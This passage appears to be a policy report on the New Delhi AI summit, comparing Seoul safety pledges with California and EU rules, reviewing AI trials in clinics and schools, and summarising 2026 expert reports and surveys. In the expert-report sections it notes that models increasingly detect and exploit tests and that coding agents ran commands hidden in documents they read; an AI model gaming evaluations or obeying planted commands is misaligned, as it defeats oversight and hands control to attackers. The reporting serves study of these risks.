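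Before the New Delhi summit, lawmakers in California and the EU had turned some of the same ideas into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

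Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, but providers that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

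| Promise in Seoul | California law | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Set risk thresholds | The framework must describe them | Signatories define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable |
| Explain the role of outsiders | Developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | Signatories usually need independent evaluation |
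| Do not release a model if the risk stays too high | No direct ban | Signatories agree not to go ahead |

California legislators may have indirectly given the promise to stop some force, though they did not copy it. If a company writes in its framework that it will not release a model above a certain threshold, and then releases one, it can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

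It is hard to say how much of this came from Seoul. The frameworks that companies wrote for the Paris deadline showed legislators that such documents were practical, and the resemblance is close. But before the Seoul summit, the EU had already agreed the AI Act's duties for the largest models, and some companies already had safety frameworks. The EU's arrangements were still changing. Singh and colleagues noted that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would centralise oversight of AI systems in its AI Office, partly to reduce bureaucracy.

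### Was New Delhi a retreat?

IAPS called the New Delhi commitments "a retreat" from those made in Seoul. This is correct as a comparison of the two texts. The two promises companies made in New Delhi don't address severe risk, and neither could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

One reply is that the companies did not retreat from anything by signing in New Delhi, because the Seoul pledges have no end date and remain in force. A company that signed both sets now has to keep both. IAPS also acknowledged that the Seoul pledges had limited practical effect, so there was less to retreat from than the texts suggest.

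This reply is weaker as a defence of the summit. Several companies had missed a public deadline, and leaders of the main developers were on a stage with the prime minister of India. The organisers could have asked what had happened to the frameworks, or invited the Indian companies to write their own, but they asked for something new instead. Voluntary promises depend on somebody following up, and the uneven record of the Seoul pledges was a reason to do so.

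The laws are a better reply, because a duty with penalties is worth more than a second voluntary promise, and most of the companies that signed both sets of pledges do business in California and Europe. Indian officials could reasonably have cited the laws to justify spending their summit on matters that other governments were neglecting, but they do not seem to have done so. The protection is still partial. California's law does not directly ban the release of a dangerous model, the EU's code does so only for companies that sign it, and most of the countries at the New Delhi summit have no say in how either is enforced.

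Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long advocated AI regulation, was more positive about the New Delhi pledges. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he told Nolan. He hoped they would begin a process leading to "binding international agreements" through which governments protect their people. If governments want such agreements, the Seoul text is a much better starting point, because it already contains thresholds and a commitment to stop.

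Companies made new safety promises later in 2026, but not at a summit in this series. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. All six had signed the Seoul commitments, five at the launch and Nvidia later. The emphasis on independent audits goes beyond the Seoul commitments, under which companies only had to explain how outsiders were involved. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the pledge also includes board oversight, and the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding.

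In December, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to ten principles for "responsible development", LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The talks had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit concerned with UK-US relations, drafted the text.

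These later pledges suggest that the largest developers were still willing to make promises about safety. India might not have been able to obtain similar ones in February, since governments and companies were less worried then than in the autumn, but the organisers in New Delhi would have been asking many of the same companies.

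## Trials and records of AI as a development tool

India's case for its agenda depended on the claim that wider use of AI would bring measurable gains in health, education, farming and public services. Researchers tested parts of this claim in field trials published in 2025 and 2026. The results from schools are mostly good, but the largest trial in clinics found no clear benefit to patients. The evidence from the summit itself was mainly investment totals and success stories.

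### Platforms and pledges

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI covers access to the basic resources AI requires, such as computing power and datasets, and support for local innovation. The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, describes the charter as "voluntary and non-binding", so its 25 endorsers can support it without sharing any chips. The summit's other new initiatives were also voluntary. *What major global deliverables were announced at AI Impact Summit?* (Mishra, 2026) lists the Global AI Impact Commons, which is an online collection of AI projects that have worked, an international network of research institutions that use AI in science, and a platform on AI for social empowerment.

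India also set a target of 100,000 graphics processors for its public computing programme by the end of 2026, up from about 38,000 before the summit. This will be one of the first summit promises that outsiders can check.

The investment pledges were far larger, and published totals differ. Singh and colleagues give "over $200 billion". EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported $250 billion for AI infrastructure and another $20 billion for "deep tech", meaning companies built on new science or engineering. Two Indian conglomerates account for most of the money in either count. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani Enterprises $100 billion by 2035, a combined $210 billion. The higher totals presumably include pledges from smaller investors, and some may include projects announced before the summit, such as the $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam that Google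 announced in October 2025.

It is unclear how much of this money companies had spent by December 2026. If Reliance and Adani spread their investment evenly over the years they named, they would have spent about $20 billion by then, a tenth of what they promised. For comparison, *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026) reported that the big US technology companies expected to spend more than $630 billion in 2026.

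Investment on this scale would create jobs and tax revenue, but it is weak evidence that AI helps poor people. A data centre in Mumbai can serve a bank in London as easily as a clinic in Bihar. India's 2026 budget gave cloud companies that use Indian data centres a long tax holiday covering their global revenue, so the government evidently expects many customers to be abroad.

### A clinic trial in Kenya

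Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, added a tool called AI Consult to its medical records system. The tool uses a model from OpenAI to read a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes, with a red alert for the most serious ones. Most patients at such clinics see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and often has no senior colleague to ask.

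*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an early study of about 40,000 visits, found that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In a survey, every clinician who had the tool said it improved the care they gave.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. Between April and July 2025, they randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference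 could easily be due to chance.

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted rate was lower. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, and at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison is misleading and the adjusted one is fairer.

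The tool did improve the clinicians' records. Experts were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when a clinician had used it. The tool made no clear difference to whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics, or to how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition in children.

Clinicians' reluctance to take the AI's advice may partly explain why better records did not lead to clearly better health. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only about 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. About 4% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so clinicians could not safely follow all of it.

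The trial is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Treatment failed less often than expected, which made a modest improvement hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that a trial measuring deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients. Penda's clinics are urban and already audit their own care, so a poorly staffed rural clinic might gain more. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and the clinics saved around 15 cents per patient on antibiotics.

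Michigan Public (2026), a US broadcaster, interviewed a clinical officer called Njeri who said the tool had led her to find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Her story is compatible with the trial, because a tool can help one child a great deal and still make too little difference across 9,000 patients to measure. A health ministry deciding whether to buy it for every clinic needs to know its effect across all those patients.

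### Better results in schools

Trials in schools usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated after-school English sessions with a chatbot in Nigeria for the World Bank. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers a trial in maths lessons in Sierra Leone. EducationWorld reported that the Nobel Prize-winning economist Michael Kremer led a trial of adaptive software in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The table also includes a US trial, *One Click Away*, for comparison.

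| Place | Tool | Size of trial | Length | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin City, Nigeria | Microsoft Copilot | 1,328 students, of whom 759 took the final test | 6 weeks | 0.31 overall, 0.24 in English |
| Port Loko, Sierra Leone | Google Gemini | 1,763 students | 8 weeks | 0.26 |
| Andhra Pradesh, India | SwiftPAL | About 14,000 students | 17 months | 0.43 |
| Tennessee, United States | Khanmigo | 18 schools | 2 years | 0.06 to 0.08 per school year |

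The Nigerian students worked in pairs at a computer, with a teacher supervising, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the chatbot's contribution to the gain from that of up to 18 hours of additional English practice.

Many students also dropped out. In the group offered the sessions, 64% took the final test, compared with 50% of the comparison group. The students who remained in each group were similar in age, sex, family background and earlier marks, but they may have differed in motivation. World Bank analysts later reran the calculations and got the same results, according to *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). That check rules out a coding mistake but doesn't correct for any bias caused by the missing students.

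De Simone and colleagues equated the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure is so large for six weeks of sessions partly because students in many poor countries learn very little in a normal year. The best sign that the gain was real is that students also did better in their school's regular English exam, by 0.21 standard deviations, even though that exam covered the whole year's work.

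The Sierra Leone trial avoided the problem of extra hours by giving both groups the same time on maths. Teachers in half of the 48 classrooms used Gemini in some of their normal maths lessons. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests, but Google, which makes Gemini, helped to run the trial. The result is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans and results, 1,637 students took the final test but only 1,423 took both tests.

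In both African trials, students who were already doing well gained most. In Sierra Leone, the estimates imply that a student who began one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06 standard deviations, a quarter of the average effect. In Nigeria, students from better-off families also gained more, perhaps because some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. These results are awkward for an agenda built on inclusion, because a tool can raise average performance and still widen the gap between students.

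The Andhra Pradesh trial is the strongest evidence for India's case, because it was large, ran for a long time, and took place in Indian government schools. The software tests what each student knows and adjusts the lessons accordingly. The effect size comes from a promotional source, the *PAL Works Brochure* (2026), which also reports that girls gained more than boys. But the state began working with the software company in 2019, years before the summit, and this kind of adaptive teaching is older than today's chatbots.

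The much smaller gain in Tennessee shows how much results depend on the setting. Students there used the AI tutor during remedial maths sessions they would have had anyway, in schools with more resources. De Simone and colleagues also cite a study from Türkiye in which chatbots harmed learning when students relied on them too heavily, though prompts designed to protect learning helped. So there is good evidence that AI can help students in poor countries, at least over a few months and with a teacher in the room, but no good evidence that giving students a chatbot is enough.

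### Success stories and the Global AI Impact Commons

Each entry in the Commons describes one project in a standard format, with its results, its partners and what another country would need to copy it. One entry is about Adalat AI, whose software transcribes court proceedings so that judges don't have to write everything by hand or wait for a stenographer. Singh and colleagues, who call it a "proven and scalable model", think that African countries with a similar common-law tradition could easily adopt it, and some are trying it out.

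It is too strong to call AI transcription software "proven" in Indian courts. J-PAL's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity*, a project description from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports a preliminary pilot in 80 courtrooms in Odisha. The full trial, across a whole state, was still to come, but the software had already spread to more than 4,000 courtrooms in nine states. The Kerala High Court has made it compulsory for recording witness testimony in district courts, according to ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing*.

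This may turn out well, since a judge can see at once whether a transcript is accurate. But even quick, accurate transcripts may barely reduce the backlog if adjournments or a shortage of judges delay most cases. The planned trial should help to settle this by comparing courts with and without the software.

A collection of success stories is subject to selection bias. If 20 hospitals try a diagnostic tool, it helps in three, and only those three send in their stories, a visiting health minister would see three successes and no failures, even if every entry were accurate. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether a hospital would have improved anyway. Penda's early results, with fewer errors and unanimous support from clinicians, would have made an excellent entry, but the later trial would not have.

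Singh and colleagues suggested that the Commons add "failure stories" about projects that missed their aims, harmed users or closed. This is a good idea, but companies and ministries have little reason to volunteer such stories. Organisers could address this by listing every project at the start, before anyone knows how it will end, as medical researchers do with trials. The Commons will also need permanent staff and money to keep its entries accurate.

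In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an AI assistant for Pakistan's trial courts and tested it in a randomized trial with 1,559 judges. One group got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to use it, so handing out software was again not enough. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reported a return of at least $38 for every dollar invested. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, so even small time savings could matter a great deal.

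### From pilot to national scale

Many education programmes that work in small trials fail when governments expand them, according to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*. The study examines Mindspark, a programme that had raised test scores in after-school centres. The students there had volunteered, and the centres were hard to reproduce across a state, so researchers adapted Mindspark for the normal school day and tested it in 80 government schools in Rajasthan. The schools they chose still had better facilities than most.

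The Nigerian trial had a similar advantage because the researchers chose schools with computer labs, but power cuts and internet failures were still common. Central Square Foundation (2026), an Indian education charity, says in a guide to the Andhra Pradesh programme that expansion required enough devices, trained and willing teachers, clear responsibilities and continuous monitoring. Most of this is the ordinary work of an education ministry, so a competent administration is still necessary even if AI can make good teaching cheaper.

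AI tools for farming have reached many people, but there is much less evidence on their results. AI-based monsoon forecasts reached 38 million Indian farmers, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. New Kerala's *How AI is Transforming Indian Farms* reported that between 31% and 52% of farmers in phone surveys said they had changed their planting decisions. These answers suggest that farmers trusted the forecasts, but they do not show whether harvests or incomes rose. Researchers plan to measure both in a trial of a farming chatbot in 600 Kenyan villages. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, acknowledges that rigorous evidence on such tools "remains limited".

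More evidence from India is expected from two trials registered in 2026. *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), registered in June, is a trial of generative AI in Rajasthan's secondary schools. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), registered in August, is a trial of Gemini in science lessons. Iqbal Dhaliwal, who directs J-PAL, told Jett and Perlo during the summit that it was critical to understand "what works, what doesn't, and who benefits". These questions had not yet been answered for many of the uses promoted in New Delhi.

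### Power, water and the Planet theme

The investment pledges are in tension with Planet, one of the summit's three themes. Singh and colleagues report that India's data centre capacity could grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030. Data centres would then use about 3% of the country's electricity, up from less than 1%. Operators already fall back on diesel generators where the grid is unreliable. India's Economic Survey warned in 2026 that rapid growth could put "severe stress" on the grid and on groundwater.

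Singh and colleagues estimate that data centres used 150 billion litres of water in 2025 and will use 358 billion by 2030. They also give a figure of 25.5 million litres per megawatt a year, which comes to only about 38 billion litres for 1.5 gigawatts. The larger estimates may include water used to generate the electricity, but Singh and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Even 358 billion litres is a tiny share of the water India uses, most of which goes to farming. The problem is local, because most of the data centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai. These are among the country's most water-stressed cities, and the data centres may compete with households there for water.

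India could manage much of this through regulation, but it has no national policy on building and running data centres. Developers do not have to carry out a full environmental assessment, and the IT ministry's efficiency guidelines are only advisory. State governments compete for projects by offering cheap land and electricity. India endorsed the summit's principles on energy-efficient AI, but these are also voluntary. Adani has said that its data centres will run on renewable power, which would reduce emissions but not necessarily water use.

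The benefits in the trials did not require any of these costs, because the clinics in Nairobi and the schools in Nigeria and Sierra Leone used models that American companies already ran. India may have good reasons to want its own data centres, such as less dependence on foreign suppliers, but it should judge them separately from the case for AI in clinics and classrooms.

### Does the evidence lower the priority of frontier risk?

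The trials support adding development to the agenda of an AI summit, because some of the benefits are real and governments could learn a lot from each other about how to achieve them. But the results from Nigeria and Andhra Pradesh are no reason to be more or less worried about frontier risk, since a tutoring trial does not test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developers' control.

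The results would matter more if safety measures delayed the benefits, but there is little sign of this so far. The Kenyan and Nigerian trials used models from the GPT-4 family, which were well behind the frontier by the time of the summit, and the software in Andhra Pradesh was simpler still. Sierra Leone is a partial exception, because students there moved to Gemini 3 Pro on the day Google released it. Several weeks of safety testing would have left them with the previous version for the last part of the trial. Longer delays could do more harm, since newer models will probably give better advice, but none of these trials suggests that a few months would make much difference.

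Governments also have limited time at a summit. Most have little leverage over frontier developers, as Anton Leicht pointed out, so they might achieve more by discussing their own schools and clinics. But that would be true however the trials had gone, and training teachers and repairing the electricity supply are jobs that national ministries can begin without a summit.

Wider use also gives countries more reason to care about frontier risk. If India puts AI into thousands of courts, clinics and schools, a serious failure or a cyberattack on those systems will affect far more people.

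## Expert reports and surveys on safety and access

One defence of the New Delhi agenda is that AI's dangers had turned out smaller than people feared in 2023. Another is that most of the world cares more about access to AI than about its risks. Neither defence depends on how well AI works in schools and clinics. Scientists published two large international assessments in 2026 that bear on the first. The evidence on the second, from a UN consultation and a few opinion polls, is much weaker.

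### The second International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second International AI Safety Report in early February, shortly before the summit. More than 30 people wrote it, and Yoshua Bengio, as chair, had final responsibility. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, the main AI developers and a panel of experts nominated by governments. The panel gave technical feedback, but the writers decided what to include.

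The first edition, in 2025, had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio narrowed the second to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a new UN panel. The report, which governments had asked for at Bletchley Park, therefore became more focused on frontier risk while the summits were moving away from it.

Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence for several of the dangers that governments had discussed in 2023:

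- **Biological weapons.** In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.
- **Cyberattacks.** In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and groups linked to states were already using AI in their operations.
- **Loss of control.** Current models were not capable enough to escape human control, but they were improving at relevant skills, such as working alone. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

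The finding on biological weapons was that companies could not rule out the danger, which does not show that it exists. It was still unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work would hold back a would-be attacker. But in 2023 the fear had been mostly about future models, and by 2025 it was leading developers to change how they released current ones.

The most important finding for diplomacy was that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. Both the Bletchley Park testing plan and the Seoul commitments rely on tests, because a company cannot act on a risk threshold without knowing that its model has crossed it. Governments therefore had a good reason to return to testing in New Delhi.

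The report also has evidence for India's side of the argument. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

### India's foreword and the American absence

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for the summit, wrote one of the report's forewords. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and highlighted "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" commitments. In these commitments, a developer promises to take a specific precaution if a model reaches a specific level of capability. He also wrote that India had "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts". The declaration his government published about two weeks later includes a passage on secure AI but mentions neither capability thresholds nor if-then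 commitments.

Writing a foreword requires little of a minister, so it is weak evidence of what India wanted. But it suggests that Indian officials knew about the evidence, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the declaration. India had also nominated an expert to the panel that reviewed the full draft.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a short summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), counted 29 countries that nominated an expert, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The report lists all 29, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda but not the United States, which had declined to back this edition. The best clue to the American government's reasons is Kratsios's attack on "speculative risks" in New Delhi later that month.

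The United States' refusal to support the report probably made little difference to the science, since American academics helped to write it and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. The political loss was greater, because American companies build most of the frontier models. By 2026 governments had the common account of the evidence that they had lacked at Bletchley Park, with China's participation but without US support.

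### Safety meetings around the summit

Bengio presented the findings in New Delhi, and several organisations held discussions on safety and testing that week. Brookings named four of them: the Centre for Communications Governance, the Global Network Initiative, AI Safety Connect and The Future Society. MAP AI, a project on public participation in AI governance, had a side programme with "Safe and trusted AI" as one of its three pillars. An OECD panel discussed how to improve the reports that companies file under the Hiroshima process.

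Much of the discussion was about the testing problem that Bengio and his colleagues had described. Models now score so well on many existing tests that the results reveal little, and nobody knows how to test for an ability that nobody has thought of. The Brookings participants considered it more practical to start by checking whether models are reliable at things they are known to do. Such checks would help a hospital choose a diagnostic tool, but they would do less to reveal whether a new model could deceive its developers, which is the harder problem and the one the first summit was about.

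These meetings kept specialists in touch and probably introduced some people to frontier risk. But side events cannot commit governments to anything, so they were no substitute for a place on the leaders' agenda.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members, from 37 countries, in February 2026. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chaired it. The panel first met in March and finished the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) three months later.

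The panel covered much more than frontier risk. Its seven subject areas were:

1. AI science and its likely direction
2. uses in science, health, education and farming
3. the economy
4. security, systems and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, personal wellbeing and child safety
7. governance and reliability

The panel cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, agents could handle tasks about three to eight times as long after a year. But the panel found no scientific guarantee that agents would follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that some already broke them. Outsiders could also take over an agent. In one set of tests, attackers hid commands in documents that coding agents would read, and the agents ran those commands in up to 84% of attempts.

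The panel also reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. Private companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025. A country that depends on foreign models may therefore gain access to AI but have little say over its safeguards.

These findings make safety and development look less opposed than they did in the speeches. The panel reported, for example, that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. The same lack of data makes the product both less useful and less safe for people who speak those languages. The panel also suggested national and regional AI safety institutes as a way for developing countries to build capacity. India could have put both subjects on its programme while keeping its development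 theme.

Balaraman Ravindran, a panel member who chaired the summit's safety working group, used the figure "0.0001 percent" for existential risk in June. On 1 July the panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a catastrophe need not threaten humanity's survival and members did not have to endorse every point. Still, the panel gave much more weight to severe risks than his remark suggested.

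The panel did not recommend policies. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. Panel members nonetheless came close to prescribing policy when they wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, but they did not specify what particular governments should do.

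The panel may not consider military uses of AI, including those in biology and chemistry, which limits its coverage of frontier risk. It found that AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but it listed the size of that danger as a gap in the evidence.

### How independent is the panel?

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown it was independent. They pointed out that the panel had named its donors but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of the funding. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The panel also had not published its members' financial interests, whereas the European Medicines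 Agency publishes those of its experts.

They also criticised the content. They said the panel presented a broad consensus when it should have shown who disagreed about what, and relied heavily on evidence from developers despite criticising them for testing their own models. They also said it gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk a prominent place without explaining why, while saying less about the harms of AI systems already in use.

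The criticism about interests is the strongest, and the easiest for the panel to answer, since it could publish the declarations. Tucker and colleagues said they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Their complaint about emphasis partly reflects different priorities, because the panel did cover surveillance, discrimination and the abuse of children. The panel also had little choice about using developers' evidence, since companies hold most of the information about their own models.

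Countries had already disagreed about the panel's independence from governments when they set it up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel and have more say in choosing its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The panel says it had full discretion over its report, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line.

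The agreement between the two assessments is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share contributors and sources. Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the International AI Safety Report, and the panel cites that report for several of its main claims, including the weakness of safety testing.

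Even so, neither report does much to support the argument that the dangers had faded. The critics questioned the panel's procedures and priorities but offered no evidence that frontier models were safer than it claimed. Indian officials do not seem to have presented any such evidence in defence of the New Delhi agenda either.

### More than 1,500 submissions

The UN gathered evidence on the second defence while preparing its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need for AI.

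The UN invited governments, civil society, academics and technical experts to make submissions through an open call, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records that the dialogue's two co-chairs also wrote to interested organisations in March. Individuals could reply too.

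The OECD's reply reproduces the questions. One asked respondents to choose up to four of seven themes, including "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and "AI capacity-building", as priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The UN has not explained how it worked out its ranking, but this question is the most likely source.

If governments could choose more than one theme, they did not rank the themes, and many probably chose both safety and capacity-building. If 90% chose capacity-building and 88% chose safety, for example, the UN could correctly report that governments put capacity-building first, even though they cared about the two almost equally. Without the number of votes for each theme, we can't tell how large the gap was.

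The question also mixed what respondents thought was urgent with what they planned to work on. An education ministry can train teachers but cannot test a frontier model, so it has a reason to choose capacity-building whatever it thinks about the risks. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" covers problems ranging from a chatbot's medical mistakes to loss of control, so a group that chose it was not necessarily asking for more talks on frontier risk.

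The submissions are not a representative sample of any population. The people who replied had heard about a UN consultation, had time to answer a long form and wanted to influence the result. A reply from an individual counted as one submission, as did a reply from the OECD, which represents dozens of governments. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society groups sent more submissions than any other group. One submission from each of the 193 UN member states would have made up only about an eighth of the total.

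Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, also reported that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. This matters for judging India's case because, if most groups outside government put safety first, many of the people who chose safety probably live in the Global South. The UN has not published figures by both region and type of respondent, so this is an inference.

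### What opinion polls add

In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and a separate sample in the United States. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median shares across the countries surveyed were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both.

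Concern about AI did not rise consistently with national income. About half of adults in the United States and nearly half in Brazil were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. Some 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with a median of 55% across all the countries.

A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. But 70% of all respondents thought AI needed regulation. The survey was online, so in poorer countries it probably missed many of the people with the least access to AI, whose views matter most to India's argument.

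These results give India some support, because people in developing countries were generally more hopeful about AI. They do not show that those people would put access before safety, since someone can be excited about AI and still want strict tests. Neither survey included questions about what governments should discuss first at a summit, or whether people would accept slower access in return for better protection against a catastrophe. Both surveys also took place about a year before the New Delhi summit, and opinions may have changed since.

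### What the Global South wants, or what governments want

The Brookings participants thought the shift from safety to development reflected a widespread wish to share in AI and a fear that high costs, regulation or unsuitable products would shut people out. Low rates of AI use in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America make that fear reasonable. Elected governments of poorer countries also have a better claim to speak for their people than self-selected campaigners do.

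But some of the clearest demands for safety came from organisations in the same countries. The Global South Alliance, made up of civil society groups, asked the UN for moratoria and for "red lines" that nobody developing or using AI may cross (GSA, 2026). In the same submission, it asked for money for capacity-building and supported a proposed Global Fund on AI. According to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*, the Tech Global Institute wanted better tests in more languages and regional units to audit AI systems. These units would both build capacity and improve safety.

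Aneja and Gupta went further and questioned whether more access to AI is always desirable. They criticised the UN for assuming that it is, and for placing opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights in the dialogue's programme. In their view, the UN thereby avoids asking who profits when AI spreads and whether it helps development at all. The trials in schools suggest that it sometimes does, so their doubt is too sweeping when applied to AI in general, but it is a fair objection to a programme that takes the benefits for granted.

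The UN consultation suggests that a development-first agenda reflects the priorities of governments more than those of the Global South as a whole. Governments' priorities differed from those of nearly every other type of respondent. Governments have to provide schools and hospitals and would receive much of the money for capacity-building, so they could be expected to rank it highly. The UN also counted rich countries' governments in this group, so the split it reported was between types of institution rather than between North and South.

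This conclusion is limited because campaigners and researchers are no more typical of the public than ministers are. But it weakens Ravindran's argument that severe risk is a topic for people who do not need AI for basic services, since groups from countries that do need it raised the subject. The UN could easily test the point further by publishing how many government and non-government respondents in each region chose each of the seven themes.

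## International forums after New Delhi

Governments discussed AI at several other meetings between May and September 2026. If diplomacy on frontier risks had moved out of the AI summits, it would most likely have reappeared at these meetings. Frontier risks came up at most of them, but usually as a subject for further talks.

| Meeting | Who took part | Was severe risk discussed? | What they agreed on frontier AI |
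|---|---|---|---|
| G7 digital ministers, Paris, 29 May | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Yes, mainly misuse | To start talks on comparing risk assessments |
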